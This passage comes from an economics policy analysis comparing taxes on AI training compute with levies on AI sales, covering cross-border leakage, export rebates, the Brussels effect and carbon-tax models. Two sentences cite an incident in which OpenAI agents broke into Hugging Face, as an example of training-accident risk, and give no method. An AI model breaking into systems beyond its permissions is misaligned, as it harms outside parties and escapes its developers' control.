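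Splitting a run between countries helps a developer even more if the tax applies only above a certain size. Suppose A taxes only runs larger than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer does half of a 1.7 × 10^26 run in A and half in B. Each half is below the threshold, so the developer owes nothing. A could close this gap by applying the threshold to the whole run and then taxing only the half done in A. But its inspectors would need records from the data centre in B, which they have no right to enter. If the developer has offices or customers in A, the government can demand the records from the developer and, if it refuses, assume the whole run was over the threshold.

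Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax. They are probably right, but a percentage tax on paid sales is easier to collect than either, because banks and customers also record the payments. The table compares a tax on sales with a tax on training, assuming the government sets both up sensibly.

| What the tax office must observe | Tax on sales to residents | Tax on training in the country |
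|---|---|---|
| Who owes the tax | Every seller with customers in the country, including those with no office there | The developer behind each large run, found through the data centre |
| How much they owe | Payments from residents, or a token count if the charge is per token | Number of chips, running time and share of top speed |
| Where the activity happens | Customer's card, billing address, IP address or SIM card | Location of the building |
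| What it must separate | AI from other software in the same product, and first sales from resales | Training from inference and testing |
| Who can confirm the figures | Banks, card issuers, app stores and business customers | Electricity suppliers, chip sellers and cloud companies |
| What it is likely to miss | Free use, contracts signed abroad, disguised customers and self-hosted models | The part of a run done in another country, and training recorded as inference |
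| What it can do if nobody pays | Collect through banks or block the service | Seize equipment or close the site |

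## Does a levy on domestic sales change training meant for other markets?

A government may be able to collect a levy from every developer that sells to its residents and still have little influence on what those developers train, because their sales in other countries may be enough to pay for the training.

### Can the other markets pay for the run?

Suppose the hypothetical developer trains its model outside country A, so A can tax only its sales there. The training run has a fixed cost of $1,000m, however many countries buy the model. A charges the 50% levy that would recover its customers' $270m share of the expected harm, which cuts the developer's profit from $800m to $530m. If the developer stops selling in A instead, it avoids the levy but loses its $540m of net sales there, and its profit falls to $260m. The run is profitable in both cases, so it goes ahead with the same expected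 harm.

Losing A's market would stop the run only if it wiped out the $800m profit, so A would need to account for more than about 44% of the $1,800m in worldwide net sales. Stopping the run with a levy is harder because the developer keeps part of its net sales in A. The levy rate multiplied by A's share would have to exceed 44%, so at a rate of 50%, A would need about 89% of worldwide net sales.

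| A's share of net sales | Profit with a 10% levy ($m) | Profit with a 50% levy ($m) | Profit without A's market ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 773 | 665 | 530 |
| 30% | 746 | 530 | 260 |
| 45% | 719 | 395 | –10 |
| 65% | 683 | 215 | –370 |

The 44% threshold depends on this run's profit margin. If the run cost the same but the developer expected net sales of only $1,100m, the threshold would be 9%, and A's 50% levy would stop the run. For the ten developers with profits of $50m to $950m, if each run costs $1,000m and A buys 30% of the output, the levy takes 15% of each developer's worldwide sales. That stops the two least profitable runs wherever they take place, whereas the $900m training tax stopped only one and drove the other nine abroad. The levy therefore does slightly better, although the least profitable runs aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

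The threshold is also lower when a run might fail. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) quotes a warning to investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed." Suppose the hypothetical run has a 70% chance of producing a model that customers want. Expected net sales are then $1,260m, expected profit is $260m, and the threshold drops to 21%. Losing A's market would now stop the run, but the 50% levy would still leave an expected profit of $71m.

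Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the return investors need before they will invest from anything above it, which economists call a rent. A tax on rents doesn't discourage investment. If the $1,000m cost already includes the return investors need, the developer's $800m is a rent, and A can take $270m of it without affecting the decision to train. That makes the tax close to ideal for raising money but useless for stopping the run. Korinek and Lockwood write about raising revenue and, as a footnote explains, leave out taxes meant to correct the harms of AI. They also warn that a high return may compensate investors for bearing risk, as part of the $800m does if the run has a 30% chance of failing.

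### Where developers' customers are

Anthropic has provided unusually detailed figures because it plans to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Reuters had seen a confidential copy a month earlier, and Business Standard carried its report as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales of almost $4.6bn, and other countries made up the rest.

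If the hypothetical developer's sales followed this pattern, the United States could stop the training run by closing its market, but the rest of the world acting together could not. A 50% US levy wouldn't stop the run, because it would take about $600m and still leave a profit of $200m.

These shares may already be out of date. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Two customers each provided 12% of the 2025 revenue, or about $550m each, so the national shares could change noticeably if one of them signed its contract in another country.

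A country's share of users can be very different from its share of revenue. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 attributed 21.6% of Claude use to the United States and 7.2% to India, the second-largest share. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) notes that the prospectus contains no specific disclosure on Indian customers. India probably provides much less than 7.2% of the revenue, since the company sells mostly to businesses that pay by use. A levy on sales gives a country little influence over a developer if most of the country's users are on free plans.

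OpenAI has postponed its share offering to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so it has no comparable prospectus. It reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the European Union for the six months to September 2025, and in October 2025 it claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide. That would put the EU's share at 15%, but the two figures cover different features and periods, and neither measures revenue.

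Anthropic's accounts aren't detailed enough to calculate its equivalent of the 44% threshold. The company spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3bn, but that spending covers both training and answering customers' requests. Some of it also went into models that will bring in revenue later.

### Does the developer train a smaller model?

A levy that doesn't stop a run could still make it smaller. Suppose net sales grow with the square root of compute, so that a run with four times the compute earns twice as much. Let c be the developer's spending on compute and k a constant, so that net sales are k√c. If governments charge a levy at rate t on a share s of those sales, the developer keeps a fraction 1 – ts of them, and its profit is:

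(1 – ts) × k√c – c

One more dollar of compute brings the developer (1 – ts) × k / (2√c) dollars after the levy. The developer keeps adding compute until this equals the dollar it spends, which happens at:

c = (1 – ts)² × k² / 4

Without the levy, the developer's best choice of compute is k²/4, so the levy multiplies the chosen compute by (1 – ts)². With A's 50% levy on 30% of sales, ts is 0.15 and 0.85² is about 0.72, so the developer uses about 28% less compute.

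The table uses k = 60, with money in millions of dollars. The best run without a levy then costs $900m, slightly less than in the original example, and brings in the same $1,800m.

| Spending on compute ($m) | Net sales ($m) | Profit without the levy ($m) | Profit with A's levy ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,200 | 800 | 620 |
| 650 | 1,530 | 880 | 650 |
| 900 | 1,800 | 900 | 630 |
| 1,225 | 2,100 | 875 | 560 |

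The levy moves the most profitable run from $900m to about $650m. But a developer that stuck with the $900m run would lose only about $20m. If it thought staying ahead of its rivals was worth more than that, it wouldn't shrink the run.

A tax on training compute that the developer couldn't escape would have the same effect at a rate of about 18%. An extra dollar of compute has to bring in about $1.18 of sales to break even, whether the developer keeps only 85 cents of each extra dollar of sales or keeps all its sales but pays an 18% tax on compute. The 18% rate doesn't depend on the assumption that sales grow with the square root of compute, but the 28% cut does. If sales grew with the fourth root of compute, the same levy would cut compute by 19%, and if they grew with compute to the power of three-quarters, it would cut it by 48%.

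The next table uses the square-root formula and assumes the American share of sales is exactly two-thirds. Amodei suggested the 3% rate.

| Who charges the levy | Share of sales | Levy rate | Fall in compute | Inescapable training tax with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| United States | 67% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| All other countries | 33% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
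| All other countries | 33% | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| One country with 5% of sales | 5% | 50% | 5% | 3% |

The rates American politicians are discussing would hardly affect the size of training runs, even if the United States charged them on all domestic sales. A 50% levy would have a large effect, although a simple formula is not very reliable at that rate.

Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a FLOP tax. The formula suggests that this difference depends more on how much each tax covers than on the stage at which the government collects it. A 10% levy on all of a developer's sales worldwide would discourage training as much as an 11% tax on training compute. Exempting business customers, as Irwin and colleagues propose, matters much more. Subscriptions brought in $789m, about 17% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If we treat these as the consumer sales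 and assume that two-thirds were American, a 50% American levy on consumer sales would cut compute by 11%, compared with 56% for a levy that included businesses.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies the levy to sales net of running costs, while most proposals would tax gross revenue. If running costs take 40% of revenue, a 10% levy on gross revenue takes 16.7% of net sales. Sales through other companies add another cost. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Reuters analysis. Anthropic sets the price and counts the full dollar as revenue, so a levy on its revenue would also apply to the 16 cents that Amazon and Google keep. For a service with thin margins, a levy could exceed everything the developer earns in the country after costs, and leaving would then be cheaper than paying.

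The formula also assumes that the developer can't raise its prices. If customers in A pay part of the levy through higher prices, the developer loses less and shrinks its training run by less. Irwin and colleagues list this pass-through among the questions economists still need to model.

Competition also affects how much a levy reduces training. Suppose two developers compete for a fixed pool of customers, and each developer's share of the customers equals its share of the two developers' combined training spending. Each does best by spending a quarter of the pool's value on training. A levy that takes 15% of that value then cuts training spending by 15%, not 28%.

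A developer may also want a model for internal use, like OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident. A levy on sales could discourage training such a model only indirectly, by leaving the developer with less money or less reason to speed up its research.

In the short run, a levy on domestic sales could have almost no effect on training meant for other markets, because developers commit to buying computing power years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $895.4bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer that has to pay for the chips anyway will save little by leaving them idle, though it could use them to serve customers instead of training.

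A 28% cut in compute might not reduce the expected harm by 28%. If the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, the smaller run may still reach it, and better training methods could make up for the lost compute within months.

### Flat and graded levies

A flat levy doesn't reward careful training, but A could base the rate on the risk of the training run, much as it could base it on a safety assessment of the finished model. For example, it could charge 50% on models from runs that its assessors judge dangerous and 10% on models from safer runs, wherever the training took place.

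The developer has four options. It can pay the levy and change nothing, or withdraw from A. It can sell A a smaller model that qualifies for the 10% rate and keep the large one for other markets. Or it can make the main training run safer for everyone. Suppose the smaller model adds $20m to the developer's costs and earns 70% as much in A as the large one would, while making the main run safer costs $150m and doesn't affect sales.

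| Reply | Costs ($m) | Net sales in A ($m) | Profit under a flat 50% levy ($m) | Profit under the graded levy ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and change nothing | 1,000 | 540 | 530 | 530 |
| Withdraw from A | 1,000 | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| Sell A a smaller model | 1,020 | 378 | 429 | 580 |
| Make the run safer everywhere | 1,150 | 540 | 380 | 596 |

Under the flat levy, the developer pays and changes nothing. Under the graded levy, the developer makes the training run safer for every market, the only one of the four responses that reduces the risk of training. But if the safer run cost an extra $170m instead of $150m, the developer would sell A the smaller model and train the dangerous one for everyone else.

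A could make this harder by checking whether the developer trained the smaller model on the dangerous model's answers. If A charged 50% on any model descended from a dangerous training run, selling the smaller model would leave a profit of only $429m. Assessors would then have to trace each model's ancestry from the developer's own records.

A also needs a large enough market. The graded levy saves the developer 40% of its sales in A if it makes the run safer, so spending $150m to do that is worthwhile only if those sales are at least $375m, or 21% of the worldwide total. A country with 5% of sales could offer a saving of only $36m, which would justify only improvements costing up to that amount.

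### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow one country's rules everywhere because it is cheaper than making two versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect, after the city where the European Union makes many of its rules. She distinguishes it from other governments copying the rules into their own law.

Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both of that name. The market must be large, and its government must be willing to write strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers. Finally, making separate versions for different markets must be difficult or expensive.

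A flat levy can't meet this last condition, because the developer can pay it in A and sell the same model elsewhere without paying. A graded levy can, because its rate depends on a training run that serves every market. But developers can easily give different countries different filters, features or smaller models, so a graded levy is more likely to have effects abroad if it rewards changes to the main training run rather than to the finished service.

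Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's idea to AI in a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They expected companies to extend at least some of the EU's rules to other markets, and thought this most likely for large American technology companies whose products the law would class as high-risk. Their forecast was about safety requirements, which a company has to meet before it can sell at all, so it is weaker evidence about a levy, which gives the company the option of paying.

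After the EU required a common charging socket, Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide from 2023. When the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, Apple allowed them there but not in most other countries. Making separate software for one market costs much less than making separate hardware, and in this respect AI services are closer to the app store.

### What developers have done so far

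In the best-known AI case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later, with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI had meanwhile given users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Reuters that Italy's ban wasn't the reason. So a country with a small share of the market got changes to the service within a month, but there is no sign that the order affected the size of OpenAI's next model.

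Other companies have delayed or withheld products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 and brought it to the EU in July. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in America and Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until May 2024. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its models that handle both images and text in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It released them elsewhere, under a licence that did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Meta evidently decided that the models were worth training without those users.

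Companies may leave a small market over a rule when they would have stayed and paid a levy, because a fine can exceed their revenue in that market and a levy on sales there can't. In the example, the developer would rather pay half its sales in A than leave. The EU's data protection law, however, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. If the developer's turnover were $1,800m, the largest fine would be $72m, which is more than the $54m it would earn from a country with 3% of its sales.

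Canada's Online News Act is closer to a levy, because it required large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, while Google agreed to pay C$100m a year. Facebook could do without news much more easily than a search engine could. Meta may also have wanted to discourage other governments from passing similar laws, and AI developers could have the same reason to leave the first country to introduce a levy.

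Developers also give up markets voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is a lot for a company with 2025 sales of $4.6bn, but Anthropic kept training larger models.

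European rules have changed training in at least one case. In June 2024, Meta agreed to a request from the Irish regulator to delay training on the public posts of its European users, and it didn't start until May 2025. In the meantime, it trained models without those posts and supplied them to customers in many countries. There is no sign that it used less compute as a result.

The AI Act goes further than the Italian order did. Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. It is hard to tell how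 much the signatories changed their practices, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed.

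## Should a tax on training be refunded on exports?

A country that taxes training can refund the tax on whatever the developer sells abroad. This export rebate removes most of the developer's reason to leave, but the country also gives back most of the tax.

### How a rebate would work

Country A charges the hypothetical developer $900m for its training run. The developer shows that 70% of its sales are outside A, and the government refunds 70% of the tax, or $630m. The remaining $270m cuts the developer's profit from $800m to $530m, so the run goes ahead.

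A rebate keeps the training run in A only if A also has an import charge. In the table, a developer that trains elsewhere is charged $270m, or 30% of the $900m, and moving costs $100m as before.

| Border rules in A | Profit from training in A ($m) | Profit from training abroad ($m) | Where the developer trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –100 | 700 | Abroad |
| Import charge only | –100 | 430 | Abroad |
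| Export rebate only | 530 | 700 | Abroad |
| Both | 530 | 430 | In A |

The run goes ahead under all four sets of rules, with the same $900m of expected harm.

Refunds are harder to time for training than for steel, because a customs office can see steel leaving the country. A developer owes the training tax before it has sold anything, so the government has to base the refund on a forecast of exports or wait for the sales. If the refunds arrived evenly over two years, the developer would wait an average of one year for its $630m. At 10% interest, that would cost it about $63m, most of the $100m it gains by staying. If the model failed, the developer would have no exports, so it would get no refund and bear the whole $900m. If it had trained the same model abroad, it would have owed nothing, because it would have had no sales in A.

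### What counts as exported?

One training run serves every customer, so the exported share depends on whether the government measures it by revenue, tokens or users. For example, A's customers might provide 30% of the developer's revenue, use 20% of its tokens and make up 10% of its users.

| What the government counts | Share abroad | Refund ($m) | Tax left ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 70% | 630 | 270 |
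| Tokens | 80% | 720 | 180 |
| Users | 90% | 810 | 90 |

The gaps could be wider in practice. The United States accounts for two-thirds of Anthropic's sales but 21.6% of its use. A developer with the same shares that paid a $900m American training tax would get back about $300m if the refund were based on the foreign share of revenue, and $706m if it were based on the foreign share of use.

Revenue is probably the best measure of how much of a model is exported, because it is the easiest to check, but it misses internal use. A developer might train a model mainly for its own staff and sell $1m of access to it, all to foreigners. Measured by revenue, it would have exported the whole model and could reclaim the whole tax. To prevent this, the law would have to count internal use in the taxing country as a domestic sale.

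Developers would also have a reason to book domestic sales abroad. In the example, each dollar of A's sales booked abroad brings a refund of 50 cents. The carmaker's $5m contract in country B, which covers staff who do half their work in A, would cost A $1.25m, compared with $250,000 under a 10% levy on sales.

### Reasons to refund the tax

The usual argument for a rebate is fair competition. A carbon tax raises the cost of every ton of steel, so a taxed steelmaker loses foreign orders to untaxed rivals. This argument applies only partly to AI, because serving another foreign customer doesn't increase the training tax. The developer's most profitable price abroad is therefore the same with or without the tax. The tax affects competition through the next model, because it makes some training runs unprofitable and leaves the developer less money for others.

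A better argument for a rebate is that it keeps training where A's officials can inspect it. Suppose the same ten developers, with profits of $50m to $950m, each sell 70% of their output abroad. A charges $900m per run and has an import charge. With a rebate, a developer pays $270m to train in A, so the three least profitable runs stop and the other seven stay. Without a rebate, training in A costs $900m and leaving costs $370m including the import charge, so four runs stop and six take place abroad.

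Dropping the rebate therefore prevents one more run but puts the other six out of reach of A's inspectors. If training is equally dangerous everywhere, dropping the rebate reduces total expected harm from $6,300m to $5,400m. If looser supervision raises the expected harm of each run abroad to $1,100m, the total without the rebate is $6,600m, and A would do better to pay it. Total expected harm is the same under both policies when a run abroad is a sixth more dangerous than a run in A.

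The third argument for a refund is that, without one, the developer may be taxed twice on the same risk. Suppose B accounts for 20% of the developer's sales and imposes its own import charge of $180m. If A refunds nothing, the developer owes $1,080m for a $900m risk. With a refund, A charges for its own customers' share and B decides what to charge for the rest.

B could avoid the double charge by giving credit for the tax paid in A, as the European Union does for carbon. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad, minus any refunds and exemptions, if the foreign scheme covers both exports and domestic sales. If B copied this rule for AI, it would collect nothing when A kept its tax and $180m when A refunded it. If B had no import charge, A's refund would go to the developer and nobody would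 charge for B's share.

### What the refund exempts

If a factory's soot falls on the houses downwind, the neighbours breathe it even when the factory exports everything it makes. A government that refunded the soot tax on exports would give up the tax for no good reason.

A training accident is similar. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have done the same damage if all of OpenAI's customers had lived in Japan. The risk from stolen model weights also doesn't depend on who was paying to use the model. Yet with a full rebate, a developer that sells only abroad pays nothing for these risks, including the risk to people in A.

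Other countries could fill the gap by charging for their own shares. But if only A and B did so, the developer would pay $450m and still make $350m. The charges would stop this run only if countries that buy about 89% of the output imposed them.

Refunding the tax also weakens the incentive to train with less compute. If A taxes compute at 50% and refunds 70% of the bill, the developer faces a rate of only 15%. Under the square-root formula used earlier, the cut in compute falls from 56% to 24%. *Balancing European competitiveness with export rebates*, by the bank ABN AMRO, similarly warns that carbon rebates may give exporters less reason to adopt cleaner production.

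A could instead pay a standard refund, say 50 cents per dollar of exports, whatever tax the developer had paid. A developer that halved the compute needed to train an equally good model would then keep the whole saving. But it would owe $450m in tax and receive $630m in refunds, so A would be subsidizing its training. Capping the refund at the tax paid would prevent that, but a developer at the cap would again gain nothing by using less compute.

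### Harm that stays with the foreign user

A refund is easier to defend for harm that stays in the customer's country. If a patient in B follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, the patient suffers and B's health service pays for the treatment. B can tax the chatbot, regulate it or decide that its benefits are worth the occasional mistake. A has little reason to charge for that harm.

If someone in B uses the same model to attack a bank in A, exports increase the harm in A. A refund on that sale would reward the developer for supplying the attacker.

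The main example assumes that all $900m of the expected harm comes from training. Suppose instead that $600m comes from training, $200m comes from misuse that can reach any country, and $100m is harm that stays with the user. A refund based on where the harm falls would cover 70% of that last $100m, or $70m, and leave a tax of $830m. The developer would then move, because training abroad and paying the import charge would cost it only $370m. To keep the run at home, A would have to refund at least $530m. Only $70m of that would reflect where the harm falls, and the rest would serve to keep the developer from leaving.

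### Europe's dispute over carbon refunds

The European Union makes steelworks, cement plants and power stations hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. It used to give industries that face foreign competition many of these permits free, including for goods they exported. It is withdrawing the free permits as it phases in its import charge, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), steel and the other industries covered by the charge lose 2.5% of their free permits in 2026, 5% in 2027 and all of them by 2034.

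A German steelmaker pays a growing carbon bill. It can still compete in France, because Korean steel sold there bears a similar charge. In Brazil its rivals may not pay one, so exporters asked for compensation.

In December 2025, the Commission offered exporters a temporary fund instead of a rebate. The fund would cover production in 2026 and 2027 and receive a quarter of the revenue from the import charge, which officials estimated at up to €632m. Replacing all the free permits withdrawn in those years would cost about €1.4bn, so the Commission limited the fund to heavily traded products, which make up 142 of the 570 product codes it examined. It expected to spend about €190m on them. Companies would also have to invest in cutting their emissions.

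SteelRadar reports that EUROFER, the steel industry's trade association, complained that the measures would cover less than a quarter of steel exports and last only two years. The European Court of Auditors also doubted the fund's structure and impact, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors casts doubt on effectiveness*. By mid-2026, talks among member states had stalled, partly because governments would lose control of some of their revenue.

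The Commission had a legal reason to avoid a plain rebate. The World Trade Organization (WTO) might regard a measure designed to help European industry compete abroad as an export subsidy, according to EUROMETAL's *EU's carbon border levy struggles to adjust to exports*. Weisbach and Kortum have the same concern about carbon rebates, although VAT refunds on exports are clearly legal. *EU ETS Closing the Export-bound Carbon Leakage Loophole*, an article in a trade law journal, argues that governments can design a carbon rebate that doesn't count as a subsidy.

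This legal problem may be smaller for AI. The WTO's ban on export subsidies covers goods, while its agreement on services only commits members to negotiate about subsidies. A rebate on AI services could still provoke other governments to retaliate.

The Commission proposed a longer-lasting measure in July 2026. According to ICAP, a forum for governments that run carbon markets, the measure would restore 15% of the withdrawn free permits from 2028 and extend the withdrawal to 2038. Free permits depend on how much a factory produces, not on where it sells, so this would help the steelmaker sell in France as much as in Brazil. In EUROFER's *ETS review* (2026), the association's director general said the promised solution for exports was "still missing."

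In September, the European Parliament voted by 433 to 97 for a version of the fund that would run from 2027 to 2029 and also cover fertiliser makers (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament pushes for stricter carbon rules, new fund to shield exporters*). On 1 December, Parliament and the member states agreed to extend the import charge to 417 more kinds of product from 2028 and to add measures against avoidance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. The changes it describes include no refund for exporters, and the deal still needs formal approval. Exporters therefore still had no rebate nearly a year after importers became liable for the charge, though partial compensation had been proposed.

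### Would a carbon rebate cut emissions?

The available estimates suggest that refunding carbon costs on exports would not cut global emissions by much. *A CBAM for Exports*, by the European think tank cep, estimates that compensating exporters would cost several billion euros a year, rising over time, for a small reduction in global emissions. cep also expects manufacturers to shift some of their sales from Europe to other markets. *EU Carbon Border Tax*, which simulates the import charge's effects on world trade, finds that the charge by itself lowers global emissions marginally and raises the EU's own slightly, because the EU specialises more in goods that cause emissions.

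In the simulations that Weisbach and Kortum review, border adjustments reduce carbon leakage by only about a third, because they don't stop fuel from getting cheaper abroad. Leakage from a tax on AI training would probably come mostly from developers moving their training runs abroad, so border adjustments could reduce it by much more.

Preventing leakage would not necessarily make anyone safer. In the hypothetical example, the rebate and import charge together reduce leakage to zero, but the developer carries out the same dangerous run in A. A steelworks that doesn't relocate still has a reason to install cleaner equipment, at least for the steel it sells at home, but a flat tax doesn't reward a developer for safer training.

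### Attaching conditions to the refund

The European fund only pays companies that invest in cutting emissions, and this condition is worth copying. A could refund the training tax only to developers that protect their model weights and seal off their test environments. The hypothetical developer makes $530m with the refund and $430m abroad, so it would spend up to $100m on these measures to qualify.

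The July proposal would also make companies that leave the EU return some of their free permits. A could similarly reclaim past refunds from a developer that moves its next training run abroad. If A had already refunded $630m, moving the next run would cost the developer $730m instead of $100m, as long as A could still collect from it. But a developer that expected this rule might do its first run elsewhere.

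EUROFER says the conditions attached to free permits add paperwork and legal uncertainty, especially when an investment depends on things a company can't control. This complaint would apply here too, but securing a test environment is mostly within a developer's control, so it is a fairer condition than finding enough clean electricity.

### Which exporters would lose most of the tax?

A small country that hosts training for the rest of the world would refund almost all of its training tax. If its residents account for 2% of the hypothetical developer's sales, it refunds $882m of the $900m tax and keeps $18m. Refusing the refund wouldn't help much, because moving training abroad would cost the developer only $118m, including the import charge. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could be in this position if it became a major site for training runs. Such a country would do better to regulate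 security at its data centres than to rely on a tax.

The United States would keep much more. If Americans buy two-thirds of the output, the government would refund $300m and keep $600m, and the developer would still make $200m. Without the refund, the developer would either pay $900m at home or move and pay a $600m import charge. If moving cost $100m, it would move and make $100m. If moving cost more than $200m, neither choice would leave a profit and the run would not happen. American controls on chip exports might raise the cost that far, and an American refund would then allow a run that the tax would otherwise stop.

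## Do the two taxes work better together?

A country could use both taxes by taxing every training run on its territory, without refunding exporters, and charging developers who train abroad when they sell to its residents. Economists have worked out the best mix of such taxes for carbon. Most of the gain in their simulations comes from a tax on extracting fuel, which resembles a tax on AI chips more than a tax on training or sales.

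### The best carbon policy for a country acting alone

*Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* (Kortum and Weisbach, 2025) divides the world into Home, which sets a climate policy, and Foreign, which has none. Companies extract fossil fuel, burn it to make goods, and trade the fuel and the goods. Home wants to limit the harm from emissions everywhere, but its policy must not leave Foreign worse off.

Home's best policy starts with a tax on the fuel it extracts, set at the harm each ton of carbon does to the whole world. Home also charges, at a lower rate, for the carbon in imported fuel and for the carbon foreign factories emitted in making imported goods. It refunds the lower rate on exported fuel but nothing on exported goods. It also subsidizes some exports that its factories make with less carbon than foreign factories would use.

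Suppose a ton of carbon does $100 of harm and the lower rate is $60. If a company in Home extracts a ton and a factory there burns it, Home collects $100, even if the factory exports what it makes. If the company exports the ton as oil, Home refunds $60 and keeps $40. Home also charges $60 for each ton of carbon in imported oil and for each ton used to make imported steel.

The lower rate at the border leaves part of the tax on extraction. If Home taxes only the use of fuel, its residents buy less, the world price falls and foreigners burn more. If Home taxes only extraction, the price rises and foreigners extract more. With both taxes, Home can keep the price close to where it started, so foreigners have little reason to burn or extract more.

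Weisbach, Kortum and colleagues (2022), in *Trade, Leakage, and the Design of a Carbon Tax*, derive the right split between a tax on extraction and a tax on consumption. Let H be the harm per ton. Let S be the extra tons that foreigners extract when the world price rises by $1, and D the tons by which they cut their use. Then:

tax on extraction = H × D / (S + D)

tax on consumption = H × S / (S + D)

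If H is $100, S is 3 million tons and D is 2 million, the extraction tax is $40 a ton and the tax on use is $60. If Home then changed the split to raise the world price by another dollar, with global emissions fixed, foreigners would extract 3 million more tons. These would replace tons that Home could have extracted for $40 less each, which would waste $120 million. Foreigners would also use 2 million fewer tons. People in Home would use those tons instead and value them at $60 more each, a gain of $120 million. The gain and the loss cancel, so Home can't do better by changing the split.

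The export subsidy wins back foreign customers that Home's factories lose to dirtier rivals because of the carbon tax. Home pays the subsidy per unit of goods, so the factories still gain by cutting their carbon emissions. A country could similarly pay AI developers a standard refund per dollar of exports.

### What the simulations found

Kortum and Weisbach apply the model to the OECD countries using data for 2018, when the world emitted 33.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about a third of it from the OECD. If each ton does $400 of harm, the best policy cuts global emissions by a fifth, relying about equally on the tax that stays on extraction and the charge at the border.

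The two economists also compare simpler taxes, each set at its own best rate. At the same cost, a tax on consumption cuts emissions significantly more than a tax on production. Taxing extraction and production together does substantially better than taxing consumption alone, and taxing extraction and consumption together does nearly as well as the best possible policy. In similar simulations by Weisbach and colleagues, adding an extraction tax to a production tax nearly doubles the emissions cut at any cost.

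Raising the simpler taxes also stops helping beyond a certain rate. Once the production tax reaches $327 a ton, raising it further increases emissions abroad by as much as it cuts them at home. Raising the extraction tax above $224 has no effect, because companies in the OECD have stopped extracting fuel at that rate.

An unrefunded tax on AI training with an import charge most resembles a combination of production and consumption taxes, which is roughly how the European Union's carbon border system works. In the carbon simulations, this combination performs almost identically to a consumption tax alone, so they provide little support for taxing both training and sales, at least as a way to prevent leakage.

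The benefit of adding an extraction tax to a consumption tax depends on how foreign extraction responds to price. When it responds four times as strongly, the extraction tax makes little difference. The size of the taxing region matters too. The EU acting alone barely reduces global emissions, because it extracts little fuel. If a ton of emissions does $190 of harm, the OECD and China together achieve about two-thirds of what a worldwide policy would.

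The model is very simple. It has only two regions, and one of them, Foreign, never retaliates. Kortum and Weisbach (2023) call the model's numbers "more illustrative than definitive" in an earlier version of *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*.

### From fuel to chips

Making chips is like extracting fuel, training a model is like burning the fuel in a factory, and using the model is like buying the factory's goods. An origin-based tax on training is then a production tax, and a destination-based tax on sales is a consumption tax.

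The argument about prices partly carries over. A tax on training or sales may make chips cheaper for developers elsewhere, whereas a tax on making chips raises their price everywhere. Since only a few firms make the most advanced AI chips, the countries where those firms operate might be able to raise the cost of training worldwide by taxing production. This resembles an ideal case in Kortum and Weisbach's model, in which foreign suppliers can't respond to price at all, so Home puts the whole tax on extraction and achieves as much as a global tax would.

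But the model assumes many competing suppliers, who stop extracting a ton when it is no longer profitable. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 because the factories can't keep up with demand. A $5,000 tax would come out of the chipmaker's $20,000 margin, and the factories would make as many chips as before. If the tax were high enough to raise prices, other countries would have more reason to build factories of their own.

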